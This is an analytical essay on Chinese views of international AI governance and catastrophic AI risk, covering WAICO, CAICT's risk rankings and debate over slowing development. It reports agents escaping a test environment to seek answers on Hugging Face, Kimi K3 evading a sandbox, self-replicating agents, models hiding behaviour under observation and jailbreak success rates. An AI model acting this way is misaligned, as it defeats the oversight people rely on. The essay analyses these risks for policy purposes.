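Feng and Zhang, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, look beyond negotiations between governments to the G7, the G20, the OECD and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In their account, these bodies and the UN agencies together cover successive tasks: forums build consensus, standard-setters turn it into rules, and development agencies help countries apply them.

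Their best evidence that rules can work without a treaty is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies adopt it voluntarily because it makes their products easier to sell abroad, reassures customers and saves them from meeting many different national requirements. Certifiers and business customers do much of the enforcement. This works when following the rule is good for business, but it would do less to stop a developer that expected to profit from releasing a dangerous model before its rivals.

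Feng and Zhang acknowledge that international organisations have weak enforcement powers and members with conflicting interests, and that developed countries hold most of the resources. They still credit the OECD with a "central and leading role", although China is not a member, and describe the EU's AI Act as a model that other countries can consult.

Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng of East China Normal University, writing in the same journal, are much more critical of the AI Act. They call the EU's hope of spreading its rules worldwide a "Brussels mirage". They argue that the EU wrote demanding rules without a strong AI industry to support them, and that European companies such as Airbus and Siemens Energy then asked it to suspend key parts. The EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals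 a widening US-China divide*).

If technological strength decides whose rules spread, a UN majority cannot write effective rules for frontier AI without China and the United States, which build most of the leading models. That supports CICIR's argument that the two powers should lead. The majority needs them less for rules on how a country uses AI in its own schools or courts, which any government can enforce at home.

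Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, co-wrote two 2024 articles, one with Zhao Jing and one with Jia Kai and Yu Hanzhi, about the overlapping, fragmented regimes to which these international bodies belong. Feng and Zhang see a useful division of labour among the same institutions. Overlap gives a government more places to seek help, but it also lets a powerful one take each issue to the forum where it expects to win.

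Jia, Yu and Xue also observe, as Li reports, that governments are taking over from processes in which companies and civil society had a larger role. Beijing has good reason to welcome this, since it has long wanted states to lead. But the technical bodies that Feng and Zhang discuss depend on engineers from companies and universities, and diplomats could not easily replace those engineers.

Some participants at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 thought that countries could manage without common rules. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes a session that borrowed an idea from private international law, which determines whose law applies when a dispute crosses borders. Each country would keep its own rules and agree with the others only on common terms, a format for reporting incidents and mutual recognition of tests. Several people at the conference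 also favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, which would require much more agreement. It would be modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. The 29 countries that signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No major Western democracy signed.

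The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that followed at the end of July, namely Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November WAICO had 38 founding members. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of them to approve the agreement, through its legislature's standing committee. WAICO was still preparing for full operation at that point, so its record cannot yet settle arguments about its purpose.

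The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and governance, and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry's summary does not repeat the 2025 promise to support a central role for the UN.

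The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states (six of which have joined WAICO), gives a more specific list of WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. By contrast, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

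Chinese scholars have also said more about help than about rules. Chen Zhimin, head of the Fudan centre, expects WAICO to raise "the overall capacity level" of global AI governance, according to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026). Xu treats WAICO as part of a Chinese policy package that combines capacity building for developing countries with opposition to technological monopolies and exclusive blocs.

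The UN's newest AI bodies were not designed to provide such help. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, but it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence, and its co-chairs avoid recommending policies. A permanent organisation with its own staff could run training programmes and share computing power between meetings. But older UN agencies already do some of this work. UNESCO trains teachers, for example, and the UN's industrial development agency works with Huawei to bring AI to factories in developing countries.

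WAICO may also struggle to win trust. Feng and Zhang argue that international organisations can bring rivals together because states regard them as neutral. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its known members. Other members would need real control over its budget and agenda for outsiders to accept it as neutral.

### Does WAICO divide the effort?

Some critics say WAICO duplicates what the UN is already building. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 states have nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network. Graylin and colleagues point out that WAICO's programme closely matches the proposed fund's.

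A more serious criticism is that WAICO will divide international rule-making. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of China's attempt to build an "alternative institutional structure". On this view, China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN process produces anything binding. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in an Australian security think tank's The Strategist, adds that China's rules would ignore human and political rights.

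The Strategist also doubts that WAICO will succeed, because a treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 won few supporters. The comparison is poor because the space treaty would have restricted what armed forces could do, while WAICO offers its members training and so far seems to ask little in return.

The Chinese reply is that WAICO supplements the UN, as the 2025 proposal stated. Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support makes it harder to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN. But in the same speech he said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, and WAICO has 38 members, about a fifth as many as the UN.

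UN agencies did not yet have a clear place in WAICO when it was founded. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme told CGTN that WAICO was so far "mainly between countries" and that her agency hoped to be invited. Some supporters also make WAICO sound like a rival, at least to Washington. A commentary in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents "two divergent paths", a Chinese-led one through WAICO and an American one centred on export controls.

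China's behaviour elsewhere partly supports the reply. At a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July, CAICT launched an initiative to pool resources for testing models, and Fudan belongs to the UN-supported network. WAICO's members have not all chosen a side either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, about three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement.

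Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and its defenders are right about what WAICO will mostly do. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation. Duplicate training programmes do little harm, because a country short of engineers can send students to both. Competing technical standards would do more harm, since companies would have to build for both and poorer governments might have to choose one. If WAICO takes up the harmonising role the RCC describes, that risk will depend largely on whether it adopts standards from ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency or writes its own.

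## How seriously do Chinese experts take catastrophic risk?

What an organisation such as WAICO should do depends partly on which dangers its members fear most. Training courses and shared computing power help countries that are falling behind, but would do little about a frontier model that escaped human control. Few Chinese experts who write about AI deny that it could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how soon that could happen and what would cause it. Some think fraud, cyberattacks or China's shortage of advanced chips deserve attention first.

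### Scientists who warn of extinction

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is among the most worried. In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, with about 40 Chinese and foreign contributors. They see AI as a danger to strategic stability, international security "and even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. People could misuse it for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or lose control of it as systems approach superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond any human's.

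Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to agree on which risks threaten humanity's survival, share testing tools that give early warning, and prepare emergency procedures that could stop a dangerous experiment or withdraw a model from use. They want the UN at the centre because only a few countries currently take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, organises the conference, so its officials probably saw the report. But the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Zeng still argued in February 2026 that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence, in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

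Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In May 2024, he and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* led by Bengio. It described how unchecked AI development could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Yao spoke about the growing number of Chinese teams working on technical safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

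The heads of two state-backed laboratories also take advanced AI seriously, though with less urgency. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article, reviews their statements over several years. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything people can, in about 2045. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, which people are slower to notice. He prefers strengthening defences to limiting AI's capabilities. Logogram points out that Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

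Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. In one experiment, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers tested agents based on 21 language models in two situations where an agent might benefit from copying itself. Demand on the system surged in one, and the agent's own operating resources shrank in the other. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers designed the situations to encourage this behaviour, so the result shows what agents may do under pressure but gives little idea of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

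Most of the statements Logogram reviews were speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. They are therefore unlikely to have been a campaign to deceive foreigners, though foreigners sometimes suspect that such statements are for show. Logogram does think some scientists may want to join a global class of far-sighted experts, especially those whose interest is recent and shallow. The subject has also spread beyond computer science. In June 2026 Fudan University published Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, on artificial superintelligence, with contributors from CASS and the China Electronics Standardization Institute.

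### Does a dangerous AI have to be conscious?

Part of the disagreement about timing comes from different ideas of what would make an AI dangerous. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks he probably means an AI with long-term goals, awareness of its situation and an ability to plan. A November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also lists self-awareness among the frontier risks. People who think a catastrophe requires a conscious machine can easily treat the risk as remote, since nobody knows how to build one.

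Yang Jianlei presents AI as a tool of production with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. Yang's essay is part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI grows stronger, what do we need more?"), which appeared in June 2026 in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory magazine. Yang thinks panic about machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything are both misperceptions that could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang is more concerned about China's dependence on foreign chips for training, the dominance of foreign software frameworks, and a habit of improving other people's inventions instead of making new ones.

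Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering agrees that there is no evidence of consciousness in AI but does not find this reassuring. In a talk on 20 November 2026, which Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How should we draw boundaries for AI agents?") reports, Fang described how an ordinary agent could become dangerous:

1. The agent can make plans and revise its goals without help.
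2. Its goal carries more weight than the constraints on it.
3. It therefore treats a rule or a human intervention as an obstacle to the task.
4. It evades or resists the obstacle, for instance by manipulating people, seizing computing resources or exceeding its authority.

Fang attributes the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Earlier methods, according to Fang, trained the model to follow a standard process. Fang overstates the contrast, because developers can also reward good conduct as the model works, but it explains how the same training could make an agent both more capable and less obedient.

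Fang proposes four prohibitions: an AI may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, set up a loop that keeps acquiring more resources, or widen its own permissions. It could still plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, so the rules would allow nearly everything that makes agents useful. They specify what developers should achieve but leave open how to achieve it, which is the harder problem.

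The accident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, supports Fang's account. Zhong Yan explained it to Party readers on the website of the journal *Qiushi*, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they escaped the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test materials and went looking for them. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. A goal and a way round the rules were enough, without malice or consciousness. Zhong quotes the sceptic Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and thinks the right response is to speed up governance,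 never to refuse to develop AI.

The article cites the accident as evidence that American policy puts too little emphasis on safety. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did something similar the following month when it got round the sandbox in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

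Some people who work for the industry ministry now treat loss of control as a present engineering problem. In a November 2026 article for *Guangming Daily*, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), Fan Yaolin, a researcher at one of the ministry's centres, argues that building AGI first and adding guardrails later is unreliable. A model that can detect whether it is being trained or observed may disguise its behaviour. Defenders must also block every way around a guardrail, while an attacker needs to find only one. Fan therefore wants developers to design constraints into the system from the start, like a building's load-bearing structure. Fan does not oppose AGI, and criticises calls for a pause as much as the pursuit of higher test scores.

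### CAICT's ranking of risks

CAICT had taken a calmer view a year earlier. The 58-page report that it released on 24 November 2025 proposes a way to decide which risks the government should tackle first. Its four authors come from CAICT, an industry alliance and the ministries for industry and public security, according to the newsletter ChinAI. They rank risks on three variables: the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will occur and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI describes how two risks come out:

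| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technical maturity | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot service leaks data | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| People lose control of AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

CAICT ranks AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and how widely the technology is used. It gives high priority to risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems, while applications still at the experimental stage can receive low priority. A data leak, such as a company's chatbot revealing customers' records, ranks in the middle because the damage would be limited but such leaks are likely and the technology is already in wide use. Loss of control ranks high on severity but lower on likelihood and current use. CAICT also calls for long-term monitoring of this risk and technical preparation for it as AI improves.

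Changing one judgement could alter this order. As a hypothetical example that does not come from CAICT, if its analysts decided after accidents like the one in July that loss of control was highly likely, and kept their other judgements, loss of control would equal the data leak on likelihood, far exceed it on severity, and fall below it only on maturity. It could hardly stay below the leak overall, so it would probably rise to medium or above. If the analysts also decided that today's agents already behave in this way, its maturity would rise too, and it would meet CAICT's description of a high-priority risk.

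Two overlapping variables lower the score for loss of control. AGI seems unlikely to escape soon partly because nobody has built it yet, and that fact is counted again in the low maturity score. Immaturity can even be a reason to act early, because technologies are easier to control before they are widely used (the Collingridge dilemma, which Li Yan of CICIR also discusses).

The scheme also limits how much an extreme harm can count. Multiplying harm by probability might produce a very different ranking. In a hypothetical case, a leak that causes one unit of harm and has a 90 percent chance of happening has an expected harm of 0.9, while a loss of control that is 10,000 times as harmful and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening has an expected harm of 10. Yet on CAICT's scale, the loss of control would be only a few grades more severe. CAICT could reply that nobody can defend a figure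 such as one in a thousand, and that a ministry has to spend its time on problems it knows how to reduce. That is a reasonable way to plan next year's work, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to how bad CAICT thinks a loss of control would be.

CAICT's judgements also depend on what Chinese institutions test. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mainly check whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. ChinAI notes that CAICT's own safety benchmark has narrowed too. Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and left out the "anti-human inclinations" it had once covered. Because CAICT rarely tests whether models resist human control, it has little evidence for revising its estimate of how likely such resistance is.

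CAICT's November 2025 ranking predates the accidents of 2026. It is part of a series, since CAICT also published long safety reports in 2023 and 2024.

### Hackers and biological weapons

CAICT has much better evidence about misuse. Together with the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The most worrying results came from requests in ordinary language:

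- People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.
- In 9.5 percent of outputs, the code could do real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards.
- When a tester supplied code and asked for a malicious version, they resisted in 53.7 percent of cases.

These figures measure how readily a model helps an attacker, not whether the attack would succeed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners tested the latter at about the same time with PACEbench, a benchmark that gave seven frontier models realistic networks to attack. The models exploited some simple, isolated flaws but did much worse against several connected computers, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant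 threat in real attacks. The intrusion at Hugging Face came less than a year later, so Chinese estimates of what AI can do may go out of date before officials act on them.

Legal scholars share the concern about open models. In 2025 a group that included Zhou Hui of CASS, Zhang Linghan and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that China's regulations favour innovation by exempting research and open-source release. Because misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks", they recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. In an essay of his own, Zhou cites leading AI scientists who warn that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He uses these warnings to argue that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions. Zhou does not try to settle whether the scientists are right. As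 a lawyer, he may think it enough that the danger is credible and that no one in government has clear authority to respond.

CAICT's report does not discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. Xiao Xi, who heads the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University, argues in a journal article that Concordia AI also summarised that AI lowers the technical barriers to obtaining and reconstructing dangerous biological materials. She sees the greatest danger in models retrained to remove their safeguards, since these could help terrorists who lack specialist skills.

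Xiao Xi focuses mainly on the weakness of the international rules. No binding treaty deals with AI and biology together, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to check that its members comply. Rivalry between the major powers makes this harder to fix. Developing countries also struggle to get access to the biological databases they need for their own safety. Restricting those databases might keep some information from terrorists, but would also leave poorer countries less able to identify an outbreak.

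She also sees benefits in AI, such as earlier warning of epidemics and better decisions during an emergency, and wants cooperation to run mainly through the UN. Concordia AI notes a possible opening for China and the United States, because President Trump and a senior State Department official had recently supported using AI to verify compliance with the convention. Even if both governments want verification, they would still have to agree on who does it. But biological terrorism is easier for them to discuss than loss of control, because they can take the threat seriously without believing in superintelligent AI.

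### The security institutes

CICIR has a broader idea of danger than the scientists do. In December 2024, the head of the office at its Holistic View of National Security Research Center published an analysis of AI in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The center operates with the approval of the Party's publicity department, which makes it an unusually official source. According to Concordia AI's summary from early 2025, the risks identified in the analysis include attacks that fool AI systems, decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes, cyberattacks, disruption to society, and China developing AI more slowly than other countries.

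The analysis treats slow development as a security risk in its own right, which implies that any safety measure that delays Chinese developers harms security as well as growth. It nevertheless rejects developing first and governing later. It recommends preventing misuse in high-risk fields such as CBRN, making models easier to interpret, and creating an international AI institution under the UN. It acknowledges that scientific innovations can set off catastrophes but does not explicitly discuss people losing control of AI, apart from repeating the official phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

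Li Yan of CICIR discussed catastrophic risk in a late 2025 interview about technological competition with the United States. Li named two dangers to the world. One was losing control of advanced systems that learn by themselves. The other was strategic misjudgement, in which rival powers misread each other because they are uncertain about technology, and no crisis mechanism stops the confrontation from escalating. The two dangers would overlap if a malfunction looked like an attack, which is the case that worries Xiao Qian.

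Li's fear of losing control of AI has not made her trust Washington more. In the same interview, she accused the United States of using ideologically slanted AI models for "cognitive warfare", and of treating China's rise as it once treated the Soviet Union's and Japan's. She described China's approach as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risk. Someone with these views can support a crisis hotline and still oppose almost everything else the United States proposes.

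CICIR's May 2026 essay went further than either earlier text, warning of the crises that loss of control could set off. Different people wrote the three texts, so they are weak evidence that the institute's view has changed, although official safety frameworks also gave loss of control more attention between 2024 and 2025.

According to The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, raised a more immediate worry on 13 September 2026, writing that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Red lines for runaway AI would not protect against this, because a hostile user could do the damage with a model that works as its developer intended. China would need stronger defences and, many officials would add, equally capable models of its own.

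### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

The starkest warning in a Party publication came two months later, in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It adds that during a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even create major risks to human survival.

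AI researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI systems designing better AI systems, which then do the same, until they far surpass people. The Chinese phrase is less precise, because 爆发 can also mean a burst or an outbreak. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it in this looser sense. Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan writes that AI is capable of improving itself and that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which supports the translation "intelligence explosion". The warning about human survival is the same under either translation.

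Some Chinese developers talk about self-improving AI as ordinary engineering. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the principle "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect superintelligence. If so, they may not understand why others fear self-improvement.

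The sentence on survival ends a paragraph about cross-border risks. Qing Yuan first describes forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems in 2026, and military software whose errors could escalate a conflict, and concludes that no country can deal with such risks alone. Qing Yuan presents the threat to survival as the last and largest reason for international cooperation, but does not examine how likely it is.

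Qing Yuan also does not recommend slowing or pausing AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese experts and companies have met that proposal with more scepticism than rejection. Qing Yuan's article asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, but also to set safety red lines, build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control. The article does not specify any of the red lines.

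The article warns that models are already showing signs of escaping constraints, but its advice on where countries should begin cooperating fits badly with that warning. Like Chen Qi of Tsinghua, Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with low-sensitivity subjects, in this case climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. Qing Yuan acknowledges that distrust has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Starting with the easy subjects is sensible if there is plenty of time, but if the warning is right, joint risk assessment is more urgent.

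According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the passage on human survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A more cautious interpretation is that *Qiushi* was expressing its own view and that policy has not changed. The text gives this reading some support. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on the opportunities and challenges of AI and bases the recommendations on Xi's four points, but does not attribute the warning about survival to Xi or any other leader. Party theory magazines also publish differing opinions. Only five months earlier, one of them ran Yang Jianlei's essay on AI as a mere tool of production.

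On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the article on its own, under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The shorter version leaves out the recommendations but keeps the warning about human survival word for word, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

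## Should China slow AI development for safety?

*Qiushi* published its warning about human survival two months after the heads of the leading American AI companies began calling for slower development. Most Chinese responses to these calls have been sceptical or hostile. But the best-known opponent of slowing down would restrict some AI systems, and a legal scholar at CASS wants the government to be able to halt dangerous development.

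### What the American companies proposed

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and regulation can catch up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for it in an essay in September 2026. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new capabilities, and creating an American safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps in capability.

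Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had already slowed down. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to protect the model's weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost".

Amodei had attached a condition in September that made a slowdown hard to promote in China. Chen Qingrui of *Global Times* reported his view that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving American companies' lead. Suppose that lead is eight months, the upper end of the American estimates from the spring. If every leading American company paused for six weeks and Chinese companies did not, the lead would shrink to about six and a half months, whereas it would stay at eight if both sides paused. Under Amodei's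 condition, the Americans could slow down for long only if China slowed too, or if something else, such as tighter chip controls, held China back.

### The charge of fearmongering

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound AI governance. He was objecting to how Americans talk about AI and did not say whether a slower pace would be safer. In the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) attributes Beijing's hostility to its belief that calls to slow AI are an attempt to hold China back.

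The experts Chen Qingrui interviewed the same day focused more on motives than on fear. Xin Qiang of Fudan, who warned against using governance to lock in a technological lead, also thought the United States was taking safety too lightly. He said American politicians worry that China will catch up if they slow down or regulate, so they put containing China ahead of safety and long-term risks. Xin had examples from the day before, when President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins" and the Speaker of the House said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.

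This argument is better than the charge of fearmongering and partly contradicts it, because Washington can hardly be neglecting the risks of AI if Americans made them up. Xin's position would allow a slowdown that applied to both countries and did not preserve anyone's lead, although Xin did not propose such a slowdown.

Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, told *Global Times* that the United States would not constrain China's progress and that China was developing technology and rules in parallel. Ma offered this as reassurance but gave no evidence that the rules were keeping up. The same article reported, without disputing either claim, that Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during tests and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

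Dong Ting of CISS had explained such disputes more generally a year earlier. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that countries and companies now compete to define AI risk, each promoting the account that suits it, though governments could still learn from the competing accounts. Amodei's account suits Anthropic, which would keep its lead. Beijing also benefits from its own account, because a country that is behind gains from treating slow development as the greater danger.

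### Chen Yixin's six risks

Many foreign readers took an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, as part of the same response. Rao's (2026) headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, paired the two. Chen's essay appeared in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September, a day after Reuters reported Amodei's condition about China. Chen had probably written most of it before then, so it is better evidence of what the security ministry already feared than of its view on how fast AI should be developed.

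The financial news site JRJ gives Chen's six risks at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"):

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, threatening the political system and its ideology.
2. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make cyberattacks faster and cheaper.
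3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, while Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products and poorly secured open-source agents.
4. Some countries monopolise AI and restrict others' access to it in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions disrupt social order, and the law lags behind them.
6. AI is transforming warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

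The list does not include loss of control, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen does not mention human extinction. Chen uses American models as examples, but Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

A slowdown would do little about most of these risks. People can already make political deepfakes and leak secrets with existing models. The fourth risk is that other countries will hold China back, and Chen would expect a badly designed slowdown to make that worse. A slowdown would help most with the second and fifth risks, by giving defenders time to repair software and legislators time to write rules.

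Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wants the rules to come faster. *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, by the American lawyer Hengesbaugh, quotes a passage in which Chen asks for special laws on AI research and development as well as on its use. Hengesbaugh thinks that a one-party state has strong reasons to restrain AI, and invites Chinese developers to imagine what would happen to them if their agent escaped and hacked a government agency. That prospect might make a company more careful, but fear of punishment would not necessarily slow the whole industry. Chen's essay, in the text published in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance"), opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition.

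### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese scientists answered the Americans in more detail on 2 December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Tsinghua hosted it with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore. The next day, the South China Morning Post reported the argument about slowing down, and Kanchwala and Faisal both relay its report. Xinhua's article, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026) ("Experts and scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), covers the opening speeches but not the argument.

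Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, argued most firmly against slowing AI development. "Development is paramount," Gao said, and regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy rather than restrict development "simply because of one concern or another". Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits and on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

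Gong Ke, the scientist who spoke about the intelligence gap in July, objected to company chiefs setting the pace of AI development. Kanchwala reports Gong's view that evidence and market forces should set it, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called it an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Gong also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

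Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, was more worried. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. According to Kanchwala, the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

### Can regulators tell which systems to stop?

Gao's rule is attractive because it would leave most of the industry alone and concentrate on systems that people might be unable to control. It resembles the prohibitions Fang Binxing had proposed in November, including one against an AI rewriting its ultimate goals. But to apply Gao's rule in advance, a regulator would have to know which systems will misbehave, and Xue doubts that even their developers know.

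Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of the British test sandbox only after its weights were public. Regulators who had waited for proof that it could exceed its limits would have been too late to recall the copies.

Regulators could instead test each powerful model before release. That would catch some dangerous systems, though a model that can detect testing may behave better during it. Companies would also have to wait for the tests to finish, so for the strongest models, Gao's rule would closely resemble the 60- to 90-day delay that Amodei wants.

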